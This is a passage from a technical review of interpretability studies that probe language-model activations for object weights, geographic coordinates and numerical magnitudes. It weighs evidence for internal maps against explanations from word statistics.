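Zhang and colleagues split the objects at random into ten parts rather than holding out whole categories, so "race car" could be in the training set and "electric car" in the test set. In a separate test on 519 animals, BERT's accuracy was 41 per cent, compared with 33 on the full list. They took this as a sign that a narrow domain makes the task easier by removing ambiguity. But the baseline doubled from 15 to 30 per cent, so BERT's gain over it shrank from 18 points to 11. Much of the score on the full list may therefore come from recognising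 what kind of thing an object is.

Zhang and colleagues used Verb Physics to check the probes against human judgement. The probes had learned only from the web counts, and their predictions were used to decide which of two objects was greater. The static embeddings scored 74 per cent and BERT 71, compared with 77 for the web counts themselves and 87 for a specialised model trained on such comparisons. The probe that predicts distributions scored only 49 per cent with BERT, probably because two objects often fall into the same power of ten and tie. On Amazon product prices, regression scored 25 per cent with BERT and 23 with word2vec.

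### Rewriting the numbers

If a language model learns the weight of an elephant from the numerals near the word, then making numerals easier to read should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a new version of BERT, called NumBERT, on the same text with every number in scientific notation. For example, 314.1 became the digits 3141, a special marker and the exponent 2. The exponent gives the order of magnitude directly, whereas in ordinary notation the model has to work it out from the number of digits.

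NumBERT's predicted histograms were closer than BERT's to the true ones (for mass, the distance fell from 0.062 to 0.057), but it picked the right power of ten slightly less often. On Verb Physics it scored 76 per cent, five points above BERT and one point below the counts that had supplied its labels. The two models performed about equally on standard language tests, so NumBERT was not simply a better model overall. Because this experiment changed the training text, it gives more direct evidence than a probe score of where the information comes from. It suggests that some of what BERT encodes about weight comes from numerals near the names of objects.

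### Whether pictures help

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, compared models trained on text alone with models trained on pictures and captions. They tested each model by having it compare two named objects, rather than by training probes on its activations. The test used 500 pairs for size, 500 for height and 654 for mass.

The test differed by model. BERT had to fill in "yes" or "no" after a question. For OPT, a family of text models with up to 175 billion parameters, the test compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, such as "A coin is smaller than a table" and the same sentence with "larger". For CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, the test used the model's text encoder and checked whether the vector for "a photo of a coin" or "a photo of a table" was closer to the vector for "a photo of a small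 object". No model was given a picture during the test.

| Model | Training data | Size | Height | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Text | 49 | 49 | 50 |
| OPT-175B | Text | 59 | 56 | 50 |
| CLIP (large) | Pictures and captions | 64 | 61 | 73 |
| BLIP | Pictures and captions | 76 | 70 | 84 |
| BERT, retrained | Captions only | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| OPT, retrained | Captions only | 51 | 50 | 50 |
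| CLIP, retrained | The same captions with pictures | 63 | 54 | 67 |

The scores are percentages, and guessing gives 50. The last three rows are the most useful because Li and colleagues trained these models from scratch on the same captions, using similar networks. Only the model also trained on the pictures scored clearly above chance on mass. A model could estimate mass from the size and material shown in a photograph.

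The text models' failure on mass is less conclusive. OPT's smallest version scored exactly 50.00 with every prompt, which is what a model would score on a balanced list if it always preferred the same word, such as "heavier". The score may therefore reflect how the question was asked rather than what the model has learned. BERT-large reached 65 per cent on mass after training on 16 examples, which would be surprising if it had no information about weight. CLIP also had an advantage because it was tested by comparing vectors directly, much as in semantic projection, and Li and colleagues reported its results for the adjectives that worked best. OPT dates from 2022, so its failure is weak evidence about current models.

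The mass test was also demanding because its objects ranged only from a Lego brick of about 12 grams to a drill of 1.2 kilograms, far narrower than the range from a mouse to an elephant. Most text-trained probes are tested on easier lists. But Li and colleagues did not choose pairs in which the smaller object was heavier, so a model could often have answered from size, as with a wooden spoon and a toaster.

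### Recent probes of size and atomic mass

Two studies from 2025 trained probes on newer models, though neither used the measured weights of everyday objects. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, studied semantic size, which is how big people judge a word's referent to be. The term also covers abstract words, so "love" counts as big and "hush" as small. They took 256 concrete words from a set of human ratings, half big and half small, and left out those in the middle. They matched the words for length and roughly for frequency, so neither would have helped a probe much.

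Yao and colleagues trained separate probes on the attention heads, the parts of each layer that combine information from different tokens. Accuracy on the concrete words ranged from 51 to 75 per cent across seven text models and their seven counterparts with visual training. The visually trained model scored higher in six of the seven pairs, and Yao and colleagues concluded that visual training helps models understand size.

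Their second measure, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen big word above a randomly chosen small one, gives less support for this. The visually trained model scored higher in only four of the seven pairs. The two measures differed widely for the text version of Mistral, whose probe had an accuracy of 51 per cent, close to guessing, but ranked a big word above a small one 76 per cent of the time. The probe had learned something about the order but put the boundary between big and small in the wrong place. Yao and colleagues do not report a probe on static embeddings or a test on held-out categories, so it is unclear how much of this order goes beyond word statistics.

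Lei and Cooper (2025) studied quantities with exact values in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*. They gave Llama models 11 versions of a prompt such as "The atomic mass of Mg is" for each of the first 50 chemical elements, and trained linear probes for atomic mass, atomic number and other properties. The probes' R² on test prompts was high in the middle layers and again in the last layer.

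There are two problems with treating Lei and Cooper's result as evidence that the model represents mass. First, they do not say whether they kept all the prompts about an element together when they divided the data. If prompts about magnesium, for example, were in both the training and test sets, the scores partly measure memorization. Second, atomic mass rises almost in proportion to atomic number, so a probe that read only the atomic number would do nearly as well. Among the first 50 elements, ordering by mass differs from ordering by atomic number only for argon and potassium and for cobalt and nickel, and the masses in each pair differ by less than one unit.

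Lei and Cooper's interventions are stronger evidence, but they concern atomic number. They placed the elements on a spiral, with atomic number as the height and the column of the periodic table as the angle. They then used the activations of the other elements to calculate the expected activation for a missing element, and inserted it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-70B. The model gave an atomic number within two of the right one for 72 per cent of the elements. This fell to 38 per cent when they used a straight line instead of the spiral, and to 10 per cent when they used a line with shuffled atomic numbers. Since the calculation did not use the missing element, the model's activations must place the elements in some usable order.

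### The limits of named objects

Regressions over object names can show whether a language model has learned roughly which things are heavy, and studies of everyday objects leave little doubt that models have. Such regressions can also show whether a model captures anything beyond word statistics. BERT beat static embeddings on the web counts but lost to them on Verb Physics, so the answer depends on the test.

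The web counts are a doubtful standard because they come from the same kind of text as the models' training data. Agreement with them partly measures how well a model has learned what people write near a word, including mentions of harvests and record-breaking animals. A probe that puts alfalfa at several tonnes, for example, is scored as correct. Using objects that have been weighed, as in the mass test of Li and colleagues, avoids this problem.

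A model that stored a typical weight for each word would pass a test with one correct answer per name, even if it could not work out the weight of anything else. Objects with the same name vary in weight, and Zhang and colleagues suggested testing sentences such as "I saw a baby elephant" next. If the predicted weight fell by the right amount, a stored value for "elephant" could not explain the drop.

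None of these studies separates mass from size. Doing so would require a list of objects whose rankings by mass and size differ. For example, a beach ball is larger than a dumbbell but weighs less. Testing whether a model relies on either quantity would require an intervention, such as erasing a ranking by body mass from its internal representations.

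## Places, distances and the comparison with word statistics

Places suit this kind of test better than animals or furniture. A city has one latitude and longitude, which anyone can look up, and the coordinates of two cities give the distance between them. There are also enough named places for researchers to hold out whole countries or continents for testing. Elephants, by contrast, vary in weight, and the web counts that Zhang and colleagues used as correct answers were often wrong.

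### A world map from Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from Llama-2, a family of text models that Meta released in 2023. They compiled lists of 39,585 places worldwide, 29,997 in the contiguous United States and 19,838 in New York City, and three more lists of people, artworks and headlines with their dates. The world list came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and includes cities, natural features and structures such as railway stations. They dropped places whose Wikipedia articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years, because a model may never have learned about them.

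Gurnee and Tegmark fed each name to the model and saved the activation at its last token, at every layer. Llama-2 reads from left to right, so the last token of "St. Peter's Basilica" is the first point at which the model has read the whole name. About a quarter of the places had a state or province at the end, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", where the last token would have indicated the location. They rearranged these names, in this case to "Iowa's Dallas County", but the model can still carry information from "Iowa" to the last token.

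A ridge probe then predicted latitude and longitude. These are its R² scores on places outside its training set, at a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units scored at most 0.02 higher than linear probes on any of these lists. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, ran the same test on much smaller models and found that scores rose steadily with model size, though even tiny models gave a recognisable map.

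Asking for the latitude and longitude of a place gave about the same score as giving only its name, which suggests that the model retrieves the location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score noticeably, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less.

The probe might only be detecting which country each place is in and predicting that country's average position. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark held out one country at a time from the probe's training data. They measured proximity error, the share of other places' predictions that land closer to a place's true location than its own prediction does. Zero is perfect and random predictions give 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, holding out the country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. Holding out US states raised it from 0.12 to 0.19, and holding out New York boroughs raised it from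 0.26 to 0.43, which is not much better than chance.

The probe tended to put a held-out country in the right direction from the centre of the map but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into latitude and longitude. They conceded that codes for larger regions could produce the same result. Holding out single countries cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a probe trained without Belgium is still trained on neighbouring France and the Netherlands.

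They also left whole types of place out of the probe's training data. If the model stored the latitudes of lakes and cities separately, for example, a probe trained without natural features might fail on lakes. For the 70B model, the error rose only from 0.11 to 0.15, so the model seems to represent the locations of different types of place in much the same way.

### Space neurons

To find out whether the model uses the probe's directions, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for individual neurons with similar input weights, which define a direction in the activations just as a probe's coefficients do. They found several "space neurons" that tracked the locations of every type of place in the lists, although nobody had trained these neurons on coordinates.

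They then set one neuron at a time to zero in Llama-2-7B and recorded which words in Wikipedia articles became harder to predict. For one space neuron, the ten worst-affected passages all described climates, and in most of them the word to be predicted was a code from the Köppen climate classification. For another, the word was "Europe" in five of the ten. The model uses these neurons, but it could use them in the same way if the neurons only distinguished tropical places from temperate ones, or European places from others.

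In their abstract, Gurnee and Tegmark contrast "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" with "more coherent and grounded representations that reflect the real world", and report evidence for the latter. They hold that language models "possess basic ingredients of a world model". They add that a map is not itself a causal model of how things change. They conjecture that it forms part of one, but say they have not shown this.

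### From an atlas to a globe

A flat map has an edge in the Pacific. Two islands at longitudes 179° and −179° are close neighbours, but a probe for longitude has to predict numbers 358 degrees apart. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, avoided this by training probes on three coordinates instead of two:

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ

where φ is latitude and λ is longitude. In these coordinates the two islands are close together, as they should be. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average straight-line distance between the true and predicted positions was 535 miles (861 kilometres), about the distance from Paris to Berlin.

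That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. Before training the probe, jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, and a probe relying on country codes would get those places most wrong. The result also doesn't show that the model uses a globe, because a probe can assign each country code a point on a sphere as easily as a point on a flat map.

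### Marcus's objection

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark claimed that language models learn "literal world models". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in October 2023, soon after it appeared, that correlations are not models. He pointed out that their map put many North American cities in the Atlantic, and that it doesn't take a large language model to discover that Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas.

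He also quoted the computer scientist Ernie Davis, who proposed asking the model how far a city that the probe puts in the Atlantic is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model works out distances from this map, its answer should be wrong by the corresponding amount. Davis bet that it would not be. He also complained that longitude on the map runs from −180 to 180 with no sign that it wraps around. This criticism doesn't count against the model, since Gurnee and Tegmark chose the coordinates that the probe had to predict. The distance test is a much better challenge because it concerns how the model uses the positions.

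Marcus was also right that the finding had precedents. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) measured how similar the contexts of 50 large US cities were in newspaper articles. They then used a scaling method to place cities with similar contexts close together on a plane. Although they supplied no coordinates, the resulting maps correlated with the real one, at 0.53 for the Wall Street Journal, 0.43 for the Los Angeles Times and 0.28 for the New York Times. Gatti et al. (2022) note in *Spatial representations without spatial computations* that such maps gave only relative positions, so they did not distinguish north from south.

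Later researchers supplied the missing orientation by fitting word vectors to real coordinates. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) reports that regression on word vectors predicted attributes of countries and cities with 30 per cent less error than a baseline. In *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (2017), Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues compared embeddings by how well they fit the real positions of cities.

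Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, probed static word2vec vectors and several language models for the positions of 3,527 cities, and measured how much smaller the error was than with shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50 per cent for word2vec, 56 per cent for the large version of BERT and 36 per cent for GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, word2vec had the largest reduction, at 67 per cent. The language models' typical errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, only enough to get the continent roughly right. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed the weak results to the small size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters, but they did not test static vectors on their own list.

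### Static vectors on the same places

Elan Barenholtz ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models*, using the same places, the same split and the same kind of probe. The static vector for a name was the average of the vectors for its words, so the vector for "Caspian Sea" was halfway between those for "Caspian" and "sea". R², averaged over latitude and longitude, was 0.50 with GloVe vectors, 0.56 with word2vec and 0.59 with fastText.

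A probe can narrow down where a place is from such vectors by combining the name's similarities to many other words, even though none of those words gives a coordinate. Barenholtz found that the vectors of British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred" were more similar to those of eastern place names than western ones. Western names were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and southern ones to "mozambican" and "dengue".

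Llama-2-7B still did far better, with an R² of 0.87 in Barenholtz's own run. Before the first layer, the embedding of a name's last token scored only about as well as the static vectors, and averaging the embeddings of all its tokens added little. The gain therefore comes from the network's layers. The greater length of the activations explains little of the gain, since cutting them to 300 dimensions, the same as the static vectors, lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02.

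Part of the gain could come from distinguishing between places that share a name. An averaged vector for "London" is the same for the capital of the United Kingdom and the city in Ontario. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, based on the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. The scores below are for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. Paired scores are for latitude and longitude, respectively.

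| Input to the probe | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

On R², the article vectors match the language model Pythia-2.8B and close most of the gap to the larger Llama-2-7B. But Pythia's median error is half that of the article vectors, and Llama-2's is less than a third. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out good predictions for most of the others. Pythia must make more of these large errors than the article vectors do and be much more precise the rest of the time. Barenholtz calls the two equal on coordinates,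 which understates Pythia's accuracy.

The article vectors also have an unfair advantage. Each is already tied to a specific place, whereas a language model has to work out the place from its name, and they were learned from Wikipedia, which is where the list of places came from. Barenholtz uses them only to show that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance once the place is known. Barenholtz also did not test any model larger than 7B, although Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results came from the 70B model.

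Godey and colleagues found that probes did somewhat better for countries that the training text mentions more often. This finding doesn't help distinguish a learned map from a set of associations, because a model would have to learn either one from the text and would show the same pattern either way.

### Good between continents, poor within countries

Barenholtz also scored an oracle, a predictor that is given each place's true country and always predicts the average position of that country's places in the training set. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any language model in either study. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for places in the same country raised R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93, partly because this corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong country. A score of 0.9 on the world list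 is therefore not evidence of a map more detailed than the country level.

Suppose the oracle puts every US place at 39° north and 90° west, near St Louis. Both New York and Los Angeles would then be about 6,700 kilometres from London. The true distances are 5,570 and 8,760 kilometres, so both estimates are off by roughly a quarter or less. But the estimated distance between New York and Los Angeles would be zero, when the true distance is 3,950 kilometres.

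Llama-2's decoded positions are better than that, though they have a similar weakness. Suppose the probe misplaces each of two cities by its median error of 758 kilometres, in independent random directions. For cities far apart, only the part of each error along the line between them matters, typically 758/√2 = 536 kilometres. The two parts combine to a typical error of 536 × √2 = 758 kilometres, or 14 per cent of the distance from New York to London. Dallas and Houston are 360 kilometres apart, and their decoded positions would typically be

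√(360² + 758² + 758²) ≈ 1,130 kilometres

apart, three times too far. In reality, errors for neighbouring cities are probably similar and partly cancel out. The within-country correlations suggest that this doesn't rescue much. Squaring them shows that, even after rescaling, Llama-2's predictions would account for only 13 per cent of the variation in latitude within countries and 6 per cent of the variation in longitude.

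However, these low correlations partly reflect how the probe was fitted. Only 3 or 4 per cent of the variance in the world list lies within countries, so predicting it correctly hardly reduces the error of a probe trained on the whole world. Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that country membership could linearly predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. Its within-country correlations were 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the GloVe vectors could predict. The activations contain a fair amount of information about positions within countries, and most of it is not linearly available from GloVe.

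Gurnee and Tegmark's US list supports the same conclusion, since a probe trained only on US places reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86. However, Barenholtz did not test static vectors on that list, and the scores don't show how much the probe gained from recognising the state, which sometimes appears in the place's name. The US list still needs a static-vector baseline and an oracle that predicts location from the state alone.

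### Leaving out a continent

Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, which removed the nearby countries that help a probe when only one country is missing, and pooled the predictions. Every representation did worse than always guessing the mean. R² for latitude and longitude was −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the article vectors. On random splits of the same places, Llama-2's R² was 0.89 for both.

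The Americas account for much of the failure. Llama-2's median error there was 152 degrees of longitude, enough to move a place from 90° west to 62° east, the longitude of eastern Iran. As with the earliest and latest death years, the probe has to extrapolate, since hardly any places on the other continents lie so far west. Africa is a fairer test because other continents extend beyond it in every direction. Llama-2's median errors for Africa were 19.5 degrees of latitude and 16.9 of longitude, compared with 3 and 8 for random splits of the whole list. The language model did better than GloVe, whose errors for Africa were 24.7 and 32.9 degrees. Still, 19.5 degrees of latitude is nearly 2,200 kilometres.

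If Llama-2 had a single direction for latitude that worked everywhere, a probe fitted to the other continents should have placed African cities far more accurately. The result is evidence against that kind of map, but not against every kind. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model represents each location by its nearest reference points, at several scales from continents down to neighbourhoods. In that case, a probe fitted without African data could not learn where the African reference points belong, however good the model's own map was.

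### Why word statistics contain a map

The choice between statistics and a map is less sharp than the debate suggests. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how one can produce the other. Methods such as word2vec in effect compress a table of how much more often each pair of words occurs together than chance would predict:

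M_ij ≈ log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )

Here P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their separate probabilities. If, for place names, this value depends only on the distance between the places, the main components of the word vectors are waves across the map, and the longest waves are the strongest.

A linear probe can add up these waves to recover a coordinate. In the simplest case, with evenly spaced positions x from −1 to 1 and ends that join up, the sum is

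x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

The nth wave accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of x. A probe with only the longest wave reaches an R² of 0.61, and one with the five longest reaches 0.89. On a two-dimensional map, the error falls more slowly as the probe uses more waves. Karkada and colleagues computed the waves for the 48 contiguous US states, assuming that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and found patterns similar to these waves in word embeddings and in a language model's activations.

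This makes a high R² for coordinates unsurprising in any system that has learned which words occur together. It also means that word statistics can contain a blurred map rather than just country codes. In this map, long waves separate continents, and weaker, short waves carry the detail within countries. The within-country correlations of the article vectors are low but above zero, which is consistent with such a map.

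It is less clear which word pairs the map depends on. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between the names of months, and the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. They expect geography to work similarly. However, *Reconstructing Maps from Text* reports that traditional word-vector models could reproduce maps only when the city names occurred together directly. Strictly speaking, the theory applies only to word embeddings, whereas a language model can adjust a word's activation to its context.

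### Results that would favour a map

A probe's accuracy on a random split of places does not show whether the model has a map or only word associations. The evidence for a map would be stronger if a probe trained without places in one region, such as Africa, could locate them accurately from a larger model's activations but not from static word vectors. Another good test would use places whose location conflicts with the words around them, such as an invented town with a Spanish name that a text puts north of Oslo. Experiments on objects in described scenes use a similar idea.

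Altering a model's activations can test whether it uses the positions. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained a probe for the coordinates of cities on GPT-Neo, a text model with 1.3 billion parameters. They then altered a city's activation so that the decoded position moved towards or away from the true one, and had the model complete a sentence with the name of the city's country. Moving the position away cut accuracy by 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, whereas moving it closer added only 0.2 points. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), a philosophical paper, treats these changes as weakening or strengthening the match between the activations and real geography.

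The damage shows that the altered directions matter, but not that they form a map. Taking eighty steps away from the correct position may have produced activations that the model could not process, and Chen and colleagues report a comparison with random noise only for a separate classifier, not for the model's own completions. In the classifier test, moving Tokyo's decoded position to Buenos Aires made Argentina and Brazil more likely answers and Japan less likely, though not by enough to change the final answer. This is better evidence because the change was in the predicted direction, but the question was about countries, so a representation of which country each city is in would be enough to explain the result.

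A question about distance would be harder to answer with country codes, especially if the city stayed in the same country. Moving Dallas 500 kilometres north on the model's map should raise its stated distance from Houston from 360 to about 850 kilometres and lower its stated distance from Denver from 1,060 to about 760. If both answers changed by about these amounts without the model being trained on the new position, that would be strong evidence that the model computes distances from a map.

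## Written lengths and weights: what models encode and what they answer

A language model can locate Dallas only if it has already learned where the city is, but a question such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" contains the magnitudes, so the model only has to read them. Researchers can therefore compare what a probe decodes from the model's activations with the model's answer to the same question, and the probe is often much more accurate.

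### The same numbers in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, wrote 11,200 questions that each compare two numbers of two to nine digits, one in scientific notation and the other in ordinary notation. They tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation.

One kind of linear probe uses the activation at a number's last token to predict the number's logarithm. On Mistral-7B it reached an R² above 0.998 across both notations, with a median error of 2.3 per cent. A second kind uses the activation at the end of the question to predict which number is larger. The table gives the accuracy of the second probe and of the models' own answers, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

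| Model | Probe | Answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
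| Qwen3-8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |

The first two columns are not quite comparable, because the probe trained on 8,000 questions and the model had one worked example. All the models improved with up to five examples, but these small ones still performed at chance level when the two numbers were within about 7 per cent of each other. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations outsiders cannot probe, got 94 per cent right with one example.

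Some of the low scores arose because Llama-2 always chose the number in the same position as the correct answer in the worked example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama-2 switched to the other position. Mistral showed a weaker form of the same pattern.

The R² of 0.998 is also less impressive than it looks. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. The probe trained on both found a direction that works for both, but the models may still encode the two notations partly in different ways. On numbers from real scientific papers, R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19 per cent. The training text seems to matter. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on numbers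 in ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts failed on ordinary sentences.

To test whether better internal representations cause better answers, Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the comparison task in two ways. One used only the usual loss for predicting the answer. The other added the loss of the comparison probe, attached to a layer 90 per cent of the way through the network:

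total loss = answer loss + 0.02 × probe loss

Average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and to 95 per cent when the probe's loss was added. Yuchi and colleagues take the extra three points as evidence of a causal link. This evidence is weak, because the probe's loss gives the model extra training on the same task, which could improve accuracy by itself. They also chose the factor of 0.02 from 14 candidates by how well the models answered validation questions, yet Llama-2 still gained almost nothing and Llama-3.1 got slightly worse. They acknowledge that they did not test whether altering a trained model's representations changes its answers.

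### Comparing distances between activations

Cacioli studied magnitudes with representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience that needs no probe. It compares the distances between activations with the distances a theory predicts. For example, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 110 on a linear scale, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale the first gap is 0.30 and the second is 0.04. If the activations for 10 and 20 are much further apart than those for 100 and 110, they fit the logarithmic scale better.

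The full analysis does this for every pair. Cacioli's 26 numbers form 325 pairs, which give one list of 325 distances between activations and one list of predicted distances for each theory. Each theory's score is the rank correlation between its list and the activation list. An ordinary significance test would be too lenient because each number appears in 25 of the pairs, so Cacioli shuffled the numbers 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled correlation was at least as high as the original.

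Cacioli repeated the analysis with 19 durations, from one second to a year, and 14 distances, from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. For numbers in Llama-3-8B, the logarithmic prediction had correlations of 0.93 to 0.96, compared with 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The logarithmic prediction also fit better for durations and distances, in both Llama and Mistral, at every layer in the second half of each network.

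The models' answers were much less consistent. On comparisons such as "three dozen" against "twenty-eight", Llama was right 79 per cent of the time and Mistral 75 per cent. On durations they scored 48 and 47 per cent, and on distances both scored about 50, no better than chance. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, had an equally clear logarithmic arrangement of numbers but scored 50 per cent even on the number task.

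The failure on durations and distances may come from not converting units. The questions mixed seconds with minutes and metres with kilometres, and the activations for equal magnitudes in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes", were less alike than those for different magnitudes in the same unit. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test in a single unit if this happened, but did not. The mixed units also weaken the evidence for a logarithmic scale of time. Longer durations usually come in larger units, so a model that encoded only the order of second, minute, hour and day could produce much of the pattern, just as country codes can produce much of a world map.

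Cacioli also pushed activations along a direction for magnitude while the models compared numbers. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as pushing in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic arrangement was clearest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The layers differed much less in Mistral, where the effect was 2.9 times that of random directions at an early layer and 2.3 times at the layer with the clearest logarithmic arrangement. The direction came from a probe with far more dimensions than items, so the later layers might use magnitude along a direction that the probe missed.

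*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) found a similar mismatch between where a probe can read a number and where changing the activations affects the answer. In Llama-2-7B, a probe could recover the first number in an addition problem at every later token. But in Mistral-7B, replacing the activations at the tokens after the first number had almost no effect on the sum, except at the last token of the problem.

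### Linear, logarithmic and digit-by-digit codes

Zhu and colleagues concluded that models encode numbers linearly, while Cacioli found logarithmic spacing. The two results barely conflict, because Zhu and colleagues trained their linear probe to predict the logarithm of the number. "Linearly" describes the probe and does not indicate whether the numbers are evenly spaced.

However, the result depends on the method of analysis. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers close to successive powers of ten, projected their activations onto a single line and measured how much the gap between neighbouring groups grew at each step. The gap grows by a factor of 10 on a linear scale and by a factor of 1, meaning it stays the same, on a logarithmic scale. They found the line in two ways. Principal component analysis picks the direction in which the activations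 vary most, without using the values of the numbers, while partial least squares looks for a direction that predicts those values. For Llama-2-7B, the growth factor was 0.83 with principal component analysis and 2.6 with partial least squares. For Mistral-7B, it was 1.05 and about 15, though the second figure was very unstable.

Both results can be true of the same network. Activations with thousands of dimensions can contain one direction along which numbers are spaced logarithmically and another along which they are spaced more evenly, and a method that searches for even spacing will tend to find the second. AlQuabeh and colleagues point out that the range of numbers also matters, because a short piece of a logarithmic curve is nearly straight. A straight line fits the logarithm with an R² of 0.99 for numbers spread evenly from 100 to 200, but only 0.77 for numbers spread evenly from 1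 to 1,000.

Neither scale explains how a model could add 132 and 238 exactly. The probes of Zhu and colleagues came within 1 per cent of the true number less than half the time. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as though a single digit had gone wrong. The model was also no better at comparing numbers that differed only in the hundreds digit (92 per cent correct) than numbers that differed only in the units digit (94 per cent). If it compared positions on a number line, it should have been much more accurate when the hundreds digit differed.

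They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the activation to a point on a circle, with digit d at

(cos 2πd/10, sin 2πd/10)

so that 9 is next to 0. Reading the digits one at a time recovered every digit of about 91 per cent of held-out numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. Most other number bases gave less than 20 per cent. This is striking for Llama 3, which reads any number up to 999 as a single token and never sees its digits separately.

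Levy and Geva also tried to read each number as a single point on a circle with 2,000 positions, and succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Neighbouring positions are only 0.18 degrees apart, so a probe could place every number close to its correct position and still almost never match it exactly. The low success rate therefore doesn't show that the models don't encode overall size.

The digit code affects what the model computes. Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, for example, and had the model add zero. The model gave the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a close one in about half. A comparable change along a linear direction produced the intended number less than 1 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues got cleaner results in Mistral, which reads one digit per token. In the sum 5678 + 1234, they replaced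 the activation of the 6 with that of a 9, and the answer rose by 300, from 6912 to 7212.

A model can encode both a number's digits and its magnitude. Štefánik and colleagues found that models from different families all represent numbers as combinations of waves. A wave that repeats every ten numbers identifies only the last digit, while a very long wave gives only the approximate size. Which waves a model learns can depend on its training. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a probe could read the last digit from a network's number embeddings with 84 per cent accuracy after the network was trained on nine-digit addition, but with only 11 per cent accuracy, about chance, after training on three-digit addition.

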